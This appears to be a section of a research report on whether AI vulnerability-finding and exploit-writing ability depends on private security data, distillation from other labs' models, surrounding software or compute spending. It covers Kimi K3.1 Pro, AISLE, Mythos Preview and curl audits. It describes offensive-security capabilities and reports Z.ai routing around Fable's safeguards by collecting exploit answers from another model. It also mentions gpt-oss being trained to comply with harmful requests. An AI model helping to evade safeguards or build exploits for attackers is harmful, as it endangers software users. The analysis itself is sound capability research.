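Moonshot's experiment comes closest to directly measuring the effect of security training data on a strong recent model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more carefully chosen text.

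For the public version, Moonshot removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared versions on an in-house test in which a model must turn recently disclosed flaws into working attacks on software such as the Linux kernel, with defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts. Constantin also reports the scores of Kimi K3 and a rival.

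| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (public version) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The full version scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the public version scored 48 points higher. The public version therefore achieved about five-sixths of the improvement without the data that Moonshot had classed as security-related. This supports the view that hacking ability comes mostly from general training, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview. It is also consistent with the public version's strong results on AISI's ranges.

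But the security data looks more important when we compare failures. Removing it doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks for the full version to 19% for the public version. A harder test might also have shown a wider gap.

The comparison also leaves out any security training that the two versions share. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, so the public version still has whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security, along with anything the filter missed in the general coding data. The 81% score therefore comes from a model with less security training, not one with none. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but this is hard to reconcile with the security tasks that Moonshot says were in its reinforcement learning.

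The test may also be very small. Moonshot has not published it, but the four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, though a multiple such as 42 would fit too. If there were 21 tasks, the security data made a difference of two tasks. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a third of the time. The jump from Kimi K3's seven tasks to 17 is too large to attribute to chance, so the evidence that the extra training helped is much stronger than the evidence about the security data.

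Moonshot did not say whether further training would restore what it removed. Anyone with enough hardware can now train the public version on security tasks, and the Amazon experiments show that much suitable material is free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so this would cost far more than $9, but a well-funded company could do it. Further training may not be necessary, because a model that lacks some piece of security knowledge can often use it when it appears in the prompt. If a short training run recovered the two or so missing tasks, Moonshot's filter would mainly hinder people who use the model without further training.

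### Models that companies specialise for security

Some companies sell models made for security work, and their existence might suggest that private security data gives them something outsiders lack. But a specialised model can beat the general model it came from just by refusing less often:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

Suppose a general model refuses 30% of a set of security tasks and solves 60% of the rest, for a score of 42%. A version that never refuses would score 60% with no new skill if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. Refusals can lower scores much more in practice, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on Cybench.

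OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers. It wrote that the first preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it did not expect the model to outperform ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. Outsiders can already get a more permissive model. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, it refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. gpt-oss had not been refusing hacking tasks even before that training, so any improvement from their puzzle training would have been in skill.

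OpenAI updated its security model in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new version as more permissive and more capable, with improvements that include deeper analysis of large bodies of code. OpenAI presumably added some security training between the two versions. A tester would have to compare the update with ordinary GPT-5.5, with its safeguards off, to measure how much that training contributed.

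Microsoft took the opposite approach with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it released to approved customers in July 2026. The *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a security version of Microsoft's coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, trained for defence and deliberately cautious about ambiguous requests. The model is small and uses 5 billion of its 137 billion weights at a time. It works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system in which several models look for flaws together.

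Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, and the system's score on CyberGym rose from 88.4% to 95.95%. That is about 114 more flaws out of 1,507, and almost two-thirds fewer failures. Microsoft says in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the result beats Mythos, Gemini and GPT, but it is comparing a whole system, which includes an OpenAI model, with single models.

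The model did much worse on its own with a simple scaffold. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, a test of attacks on web applications, and zero in all three parts of ExploitGym. The zeros could come from refusals, the model's small size or a lack of training in writing exploits. Microsoft gives no scores for MAI-Code-1-Flash, so outsiders can't tell whether the security training added skill or whether the added caution lowered the score. The improvement in MDASH may also be partly due to price, because a cheaper model can search more code for the same money.

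Microsoft discloses more than most labs about what it trains on. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists public code from GitHub, web pages, licensed data and private datasets whose suppliers are confidential. The security training used artificial tasks and reinforcement learning in working copies of real software, and covered scanning code, proving that a flaw exists and repairing it. An outsider could imitate the method but would have to build the tasks. Microsoft also advertises its long experience of defending large networks, but the summary lists no dataset from its own security incidents. Any private advantage Microsoft has here is probably in the tasks its experts designed.

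Microsoft's specialised model does about 95% of the work in MDASH, according to David Weston, the company's head of AI security (Axios, *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026). The system still sends the tasks that need the most computation to GPT-5.4, a general model.

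## Training on the outputs of a company's model

Amazon's researchers trained models on security puzzles by having them imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek's V3. In this method, called distillation, a developer collects the answers of a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Anyone can repeat the Amazon experiments because V3's weights are public. But when the teacher is a closed model, the developer is using a standard method to copy an ability that another company may have produced by private means, so the student's success is poor evidence of what public methods alone can do.

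### What a teacher provides

During training, the student goes through the teacher's answer one token at a time and estimates how likely each next token is. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −average of ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, each token adds 2.3 to the training loss if the student gave it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 if the student gave it 90%. Reducing this loss gradually leads the student to write what the teacher would have written, but the student's developer does not learn how to train a teacher.

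A teacher model helps most with tasks that the student almost never solves, because reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reward. Suppose the student solves a kind of task once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher solves it half the time. Collecting 500 successful attempts, about as many as CTF-Dojo used, would take roughly 500,000 attempts by the student but only 1,000 by the teacher. At a hypothetical price of $2 per attempt, the student's attempts would cost $1 million and the teacher's would cost $2,000.

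*CyberFactory* (2026) turned public records of known flaws into tasks that software can check, had a teacher model solve them, and trained a model called OpenAegis on the successful attempts. With a one-hour limit, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of CyberGym. The Qwen 3.5 model it started from solved 29.6%, and GLM-5.2 solved 43.3% in the same scaffold. The teacher had a written procedure for analysing flaws. OpenAegis never received the procedure but worked in a similar way, so it had learned some of the teacher's method as well as its answers. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that its seven-person team raised open-weight models to as much as 63.24% on CyberGym by training them on checked examples from stronger teacher models.

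A model can depend on another company's model even if this last stage of its training is documented. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 partly on Claude's answers. If so, some of OpenAegis's ability may come from Claude, whichever teacher model the CyberFactory researchers used.

### Fast followers

Distillation makes a short lag weaker evidence that public methods suffice. In the earlier invented example, a match after five months had a probability of 0.5 if public methods suffice and 0.4 if the lab has a secret. A follower that can train on the lab's answers doesn't need to discover the secret, so the second probability might also be 0.5, in which case the match would not be evidence either way.

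A company that trains on another company's model outputs gains an ability without learning how the other company developed it, and needs new outputs whenever the original model improves. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also said that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

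A follower's reported costs can be misleading too. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They wrote that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it had acquired through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If they are right, a developer that couldn't distill another company's model would have to pay for more than the final training run to match DeepSeek's result.

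### The accusation against Moonshot

American labs complained about Moonshot and other Chinese developers months before Kimi K3 appeared. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, partly because data about the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic listed reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision among the skills Moonshot was after, but did not list hacking. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate training method but objects to covert, large-scale copying without permission.

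The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that within a week, the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Fable and Nvidia chips to build K3, and threatened sanctions. Kratsios added that Moonshot had an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

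Moonshot did not respond to questions about its training or the allegations, according to the news site Forkast, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, did. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that producing a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. China's Ministry of Commerce also cited the short interval between Chinese and American releases. It said the accusation lacked any evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

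Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built the whole model from Fable's answers, but it could have added them at the end. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, according to Irregular. Suppose Moonshot trained a nearly finished version on 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each (both figures are invented):

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹ weights) × (5 × 10¹⁰ tokens) ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

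At the speed assumed earlier for a frontier run, 1,000 chips would finish this in less than a day. Collecting the answers and testing the result would take longer, but 15 days could be enough. Xia's dates also have no bearing on whether Moonshot trained on older Claude models.

The evidence that it did became stronger in September. The three agencies wrote in their advisory that Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models since mid-2025. None of the six companies named in it responded to requests for comment. The same month, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and said the company had used Claude's answers as training data. Some of those exchanges may have come too late to be used in training Kimi K3.

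But Anthropic described this as distillation of its Opus models. It wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. Its report therefore does not support the White House's narrower claim about Fable. There is still fairly good evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude, although much of it comes from a competitor whose logs outsiders can't inspect.

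Z.ai's case is more relevant to hacking. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy American models' hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on Fable because the safeguards interfered, and instead collected answers to security puzzles from another American lab's model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.3 later produced nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview in one test. Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits, so if Z.ai copied the skill from another model, it was probably the other lab's. Z.ai's own reinforcement learning could also explain the improvement. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview, so Z.ai apparently came close to that model's level without copying it.

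### Whether filters explain Kimi K3's weak exploits

Kimi K3 was strong in general but completed none of the 41 Chrome exploits in the British and American test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain this contrast. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but few exploits, and a model trained on it would learn much less about exploits than about programming. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

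The idea is plausible, but other explanations predict the same zero. They differ in what else should be true.

| Explanation | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| Filters kept attacks out of the teacher's answers | The weakness persists until the student gets attack data from somewhere else |
| Moonshot did too little reinforcement learning | More of it fixes the weakness without a new teacher |
| Testers did not get the best out of the model | Other testers get much better results |
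| Kimi K3's general benchmark scores flattered it | It also disappoints on unfamiliar tasks outside hacking |
| The Chrome test is unusually hard | The model writes working exploits on other tests |

Two test results directly support the last explanation. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit test, and in Irregular's short tasks it often built attacks by adapting public techniques. It therefore knew how to write some exploits, and it could have learned this from public write-ups, which Anthropic's filters don't affect.

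Poor testing probably explains little of Kimi K3's failure on the hardest tasks. Irregular ran its own copy of the model and also found that it failed the hardest tasks, although Irregular used different tasks and may not have got the best out of the model either.

Another problem for the filter hypothesis is that Claude Opus 4.6 also almost never completed an exploit in the Firefox test, even though Anthropic's filters on public answers did not limit what Anthropic could train it on. Kimi K3's zero on the test is more surprising, because its general scores were closer to those of Fable 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.6. But Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks. If so, the gap between its general ability and its exploit score, which the hypothesis is meant to explain, is smaller than it looks.

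Anthropic's research also counts against the hypothesis. The company says that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous abilities, including hacking, even when the collected answers contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no scores for this, and the claim helps its case for stricter rules on distillation. But the claim fits the other evidence that hacking ability comes largely from general training.

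The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are the best test so far of whether a student of a filtered teacher stays weak at exploits. Moonshot trained the public version much further without the security data, and it solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit test. It should have remained weak if missing attack examples had been the main obstacle. This is strong evidence against the idea that such a student stays weak, and it favours the explanation that Kimi K3 had too little reinforcement learning.

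A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true, in which the filters caused a gap in July that Moonshot's later training closed. The filters would then have delayed Moonshot by about 14 weeks, the time between the two releases. Moonshot might also have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on answers from other models, or failed to remove all the attack material. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same 41 Chrome flaws would give a cleaner comparison, because Moonshot's test is easier for Kimi K3 and may be very small.

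Researchers could test the filter hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same student model on answers from an open-weight teacher that can write complete exploits. One copy's training data would include the exploits, and the other's would have ordinary programming in their place. If the copy trained without exploits did as well on programming but much worse on a private exploit test, that would support the hypothesis. Starting from a fully open model would let researchers check what was in the student's earlier training data.

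### What would show independence

The most useful evidence would be a record of the training data that covers every stage of training and names any model that wrote some of the data. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, code and some of its training software, but only described how it collected the data. Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the data came from Claude. The record also has to include the starting model, as OpenAegis shows.

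A developer could also retrain its model without the answers from other companies' models, at the same cost, and publish the difference in performance. Moonshot has already made this kind of comparison with security data. A small difference would show that the developer hadn't needed those answers, even if it had used them. Independent testers would have to check that the replacement data didn't contain the same answers under another label.

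If the data stays secret, the best evidence would be success on tasks that no available teacher can solve. Beating a teacher by a few points is not enough. In Amazon's Cyber-Zero experiment, the student slightly outscored DeepSeek V3, probably because the researchers had trained it only on V3's successful attempts. Testers would need tasks that the teachers fail even after many attempts, and they would need to test the teachers with the public safeguards on, as an outsider would find them.

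The nearest candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro's single success on the harder version of AISI's Doing Life network, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to complete. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has completed Zero Energy, a harder range, and Moonshot AI was already comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Astra in October. So a teacher model that could do the task may have existed, although its safeguards might have stopped it from giving Moonshot the answers.

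## Software around the model and money spent running it

An outsider who can neither train nor copy a better model can still improve the software around an existing one, or pay to run it for longer. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, wrote that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", where "moat" means an advantage that competitors can't easily match. The claim also promotes AISLE's own system, but if it is true, a small skilled team using models available to anyone could do most of what a frontier lab can.

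### The stages of a search

Fort divides the work of a flaw-finding system into stages, roughly as follows:

1. Choosing code. A large program can have tens of thousands of files. The system either picks the ones most likely to contain a flaw, such as those that handle data from strangers, or goes through them all.
2. Spotting a flaw. A model reads a piece of code and reports what might be wrong with it.
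3. Checking. A second model argues against the report, or software runs the program with an input that should trigger the flaw.
4. Judging severity. A crash that any stranger can cause over the internet is serious, while the same crash behind a rarely used setting may hardly matter.
5. Building something, either a patch that repairs the flaw or an exploit that uses it.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview for the whole sequence, but a different model, an ordinary program or a person could do any of the stages. Errors in how a program handles memory are the easiest to check, because a standard tool reports them as they happen. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla were real. Rating severity takes more judgement. Contractors whom Anthropic paid to review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports gave exactly the same severity rating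 as the model in 89% of them.

### AISLE's April tests

Fort's team extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models in a single request, with no tools. All eight models spotted the first flaw, a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD. One of these models uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. To find the flaw, a model has to work out what happens when a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 explained most of it, but the other six models missed an essential part. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust".

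These tests skipped the first stage, because people had already chosen the code. Some prompts also contained hints about where to look for flaws. Fort acknowledged both points and called the results an upper limit on how well the models would perform in a fully automatic search.

A reader then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test with six models, three times each. GPT-OSS-120b recognised the repair every time, Qwen3 32B did so twice and Mistral's Codestral once. The other three models were wrong every time, bringing the total to 12 false alarms in 18 runs. This makes the perfect score on the original code much less impressive, because a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored just as well.

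### Why false alarms dominate

False alarms matter so much because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten contain a serious flaw (all the numbers in this example are invented). A model spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions:

share of reports that are real = 9 / (9 + 0.10 × 9,990) = 9 / 1,008 ≈ 0.9%

At an hour per report, one person would need about 25 weeks to find the nine flaws. A model that found all ten would raise the share of reports that are real flaws only to 1.0%. Cutting the original model's false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to about 8%. Adding a second model that removed 95% of the original false alarms and one real flaw would leave 58 reports, of which eight, or 14%, would be real flaws.

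At the rate in Fort's retest, 12 in 18, the model would raise 6,660 false alarms. That probably overstates the problem, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like a flawed one and the prompts encouraged the models to find something. But the arithmetic supports Fort's general thesis, since the checking stage improves the result more than a model better at spotting flaws would. It also shows why his first test, which measured only how often models spotted flaws, was weak evidence for that thesis.

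### Taking away the hints

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, thought AISLE's hints had revealed the answers. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight runs per model and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Given the whole file, the models almost always failed. Three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the FreeBSD flaw as their main finding in two of 24 runs. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting something else. Given just the faulty function, the three models identified the kind of flaw in all 24 runs.

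For the FreeBSD flaw, isolating the function seems to have helped far more than AISLE's hints did. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even with the function isolated. Opus 4.6 gave the full explanation once in eight runs, and Gemini never got close. Semgrep did not test the models on the repaired functions, so some of the 24 successes may have come from models that would have reported a flaw in those too.

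Software can isolate the code that a model needs to examine. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a workflow built on opencode, a free coding agent. The model first divides a file into pieces, then a separate copy of the model investigates each piece and can look up other files. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each found it in all three runs, and also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. On FFmpeg and another cryptography library, wolfSSL, they found the right area of the code but not the right flaw.

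Fort took this approach further with a scanner called nano-analyzer. It prompts a cheap model to write a short security briefing on a file, then to look for flaws, and then to try to refute each finding over several more rounds. The table shows how the FreeBSD results depended on what the model was given.

| Test | What the model received | Runs that found the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, three closed models | The faulty function | 24 of 24 |
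| Semgrep, three closed models | The whole file | 2 of 24 |
| Vidoc Security, two closed models | The whole file, which the model divided up | 6 of 6 |
| Fort's nano-analyzer, six models | The whole file, with a briefing and checks | 13 of 18 |

All four tests included GPT-5.4. Given the whole file, it found the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain request, three of three with Vidoc's workflow, and three of three with nano-analyzer. The software made a large difference. The prompts and scoring also differed, but this is about as close as public evidence comes to comparing different software on the same model.

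Fort ran both tests on three small models, GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B, and the results show what the checking stage adds. In single requests, the models spotted the flaw in all nine runs but recognised the repaired code as fixed in only five of nine. Within nano-analyzer, they spotted the flaw in six of nine runs and raised no false alarm about it on the repaired code in eight of nine. The scanner missed the flaw more often but raised far fewer false alarms, which is usually a good tradeoff when flaws are rare.

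The model still mattered. In Vidoc's workflow, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none of its three. If the two models had been equally good at finding it, the chance that all three successes in the six runs came from Opus would have been one in twenty.

### Searching without knowing the answer

In all of these replications, someone had picked a file they knew contained a flaw, which is a considerable head start. Vidoc Security, which also sells a security product, put its cost at under $30 per file, but the core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files. Analyzing them all the same way could cost as much as $1 million.

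Fort reports in *System Over Model* that he scanned all of that core with nano-analyzer, using OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of findings after the automatic checks. His team looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs cost under $100 in total.

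The $100 apparently leaves out people's time and the coding assistants that helped with the final review, which may well have run on much stronger models. Nobody examined most of the hundreds of findings, so the share of false alarms is unknown. Fort also expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found. The public scanner is therefore a demonstration, and AISLE keeps the actual product to itself. If Fort is right that the system is what counts, his own company has a private advantage that outsiders can't inspect either.

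Niels Provos, a security engineer who had added the faulty OpenBSD code himself in 1998, built and published a more elaborate system called IronCurtain. He wrote on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, that one agent directs the search without reading the code. It reads a running journal of what the other agents have tried and chooses which one to run next. The others propose flaws and write small test programs to confirm them.

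Provos reports previously unknown vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Opus 4.6 found one in a media framework. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1 found another, 18 years old, in a library that many internet services use, and wrote a test that confirmed it. These findings are better evidence than any replication, because nobody could have leaked the answers into a prompt. Provos withheld the details until the maintainers had dealt with the flaws, so readers had to trust his claims without being able to check them, as they had to trust Anthropic's in April.

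Provos's account also shows the limits of the public tools. Confirming the media flaw in the complete program took some human guidance. He assessed the severity of the GLM 5.1 finding himself with Opus 4.7, which he considered stronger for analysis of that depth. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow at all. He concludes that good software still needs a reasonably capable model, but that open-weight models have become capable enough.

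### Rival systems on curl

The file-transfer library curl offers the best comparison of complete systems, because its maintainers have tried many of them and judge which reports are valid. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) covers the first scan with Mythos, in May. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes. Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected three because the documentation already described the behaviour. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

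He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. But flaws remained in curl after the scan. Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* quotes AISLE's count of 18 further vulnerabilities, of which AISLE had found six and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found one each.

Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos and Codex Security had no further findings. AISLE then ran its system and sent in 29 reports, and within days the curl team had accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, stresses that the labs' zero result was public before AISLE began, so AISLE could not have chosen a flattering comparison afterwards. By October AISLE was credited with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

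This is strong evidence that a company can lead in finding flaws without being a frontier lab, but poor evidence of why. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits "a team of skilled humans" along with the tool, and several AISLE engineers had worked on curl for about a year. Mythos's May result came from a single scan that someone else ran for Stenberg. The two efforts therefore differed in model, software, people and probably hours. AISLE says in Fort's *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that it uses widely available models, but these could include frontier labs' closed models. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who was seeing similar results, wrote that he had "no idea what Aisle is doing differently".

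In November Anthropic's free-standing service for open-source projects, OSS-Scanner, had its turn. It reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The scanner was otherwise good at spotting defects, since 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something real, but it was bad at judging which defects mattered. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of its reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

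That is far below the 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic reported in April. Part of the difference may be that the judges were contractors in April and the software's own maintainers in November. The curl team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the scanner uses. Even so, the scanner found five vulnerabilities after a year of work by AISLE. Unless those flaws were new to the code, each system was missing some that the other could find.

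### The same browser, from finding to exploiting

For exploits, the evidence that the model matters is much stronger. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. But when Anthropic tested whether models could exploit Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, against 181 for Mythos Preview.

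Mythos Preview gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. Carlini and colleagues turned the experiment into a formal benchmark between the two rounds, so conditions may have differed. But a small change in the test could hardly explain such a wide gap, so most of it must come from the model.

Anthropic reports that every model tested on ExploitBench's Chrome flaws could trigger them, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress on the next stage. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier after that, which it did in over half of the 41 cases.

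The replications of Mythos Preview's findings don't contradict this, because none of them tested a complete exploit. Vidoc Security did not attempt one, and IronCurtain's workflow ends with proof that a flaw exists. Fort asked his small models how they would overcome one obstacle in the FreeBSD attack. None suggested Mythos Preview's solution, but several suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort thinks this creative step sets Mythos Preview apart, though he expects that giving the small models tools would narrow the gap.

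### Why finding is easier to spread around

A search for flaws divides easily into small, separate jobs. Many cheap models can each read a different file at the same time, and a mistake in one file does no harm to the work on another. Repetition also helps. If a model has probability p of spotting a flaw each time it looks, then:

chance of spotting it in n looks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that detects a flaw in only 5% of runs has a 90% chance of detecting it at least once in 45 runs. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a system that relies on repeated runs also needs a good way to check its findings.

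Each step of an exploit depends on the one before, so a slightly less reliable model fails far more often, as in the earlier example of a 20-step exploit. Someone searching for flaws can also succeed by finding any flaw in any file, whereas someone writing an exploit has to deal with one particular flaw and the defences around it.

In principle, repetition could make up for this too. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 0.7% of them, and about 340 attempts would give it a 90% chance of at least one exploit. But this calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Successes tend to cluster on the easiest flaws, and a model that misses the necessary idea on one attempt will probably miss it on the next.

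A model that writes better exploits is also better at finding flaws, which complicates Fort's thesis. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in avoiding false alarms and ranking flaws by importance. A stronger model can therefore improve the checking stage, the part of the system that Fort says makes up for weaker models. The advantage may not last, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits by August.

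### What money can replace

Money buys more looks, longer looks and more checking. The clearest measurement of longer looks is the one by Lyptus Research, in which five times as many tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If the horizon rises as a power of the budget, the exponent is:

ln(10.5 / 3.1) / ln 5 ≈ 0.76

A model would need about 2.5 times as many tokens (2^(1/0.76)) to double its horizon, which would roughly close the gap that Lyptus found between open-weight and closed models. The evidence for this estimate is weak because it comes from one model at two budgets, and the owner of the closed model can raise its budget too. As a rough comparison from practice, an IronCurtain search took about 10 million tokens with Opus or Sonnet and an average of 27 million with GLM 5.1.

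Open-weight models are often cheap enough for this. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, both for a simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens and for short tasks that both models solved every time.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
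| Short task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Short task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

With 2.5 times the tokens, an attack by GLM-5.2 would cost about $115, somewhat more than one by Opus 4.6, while one by DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $3. But V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 in the network attack, and getting 71 attempts for the price of one would help little if they all stalled at the same point. The figures for short tasks also make the cheap models look better than they are, because they exclude every task that one of the models sometimes failed. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

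The prices in IronCurtain's case were closer together. A search cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 cost in the same range as Sonnet because it used more tokens, which offset its lower price per token.

Spending alone could account for much of the rise in recorded flaws after Project Glasswing began. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The $100 million in promised credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size, which would turn up many flaws with any competent model. The same researchers also found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6.

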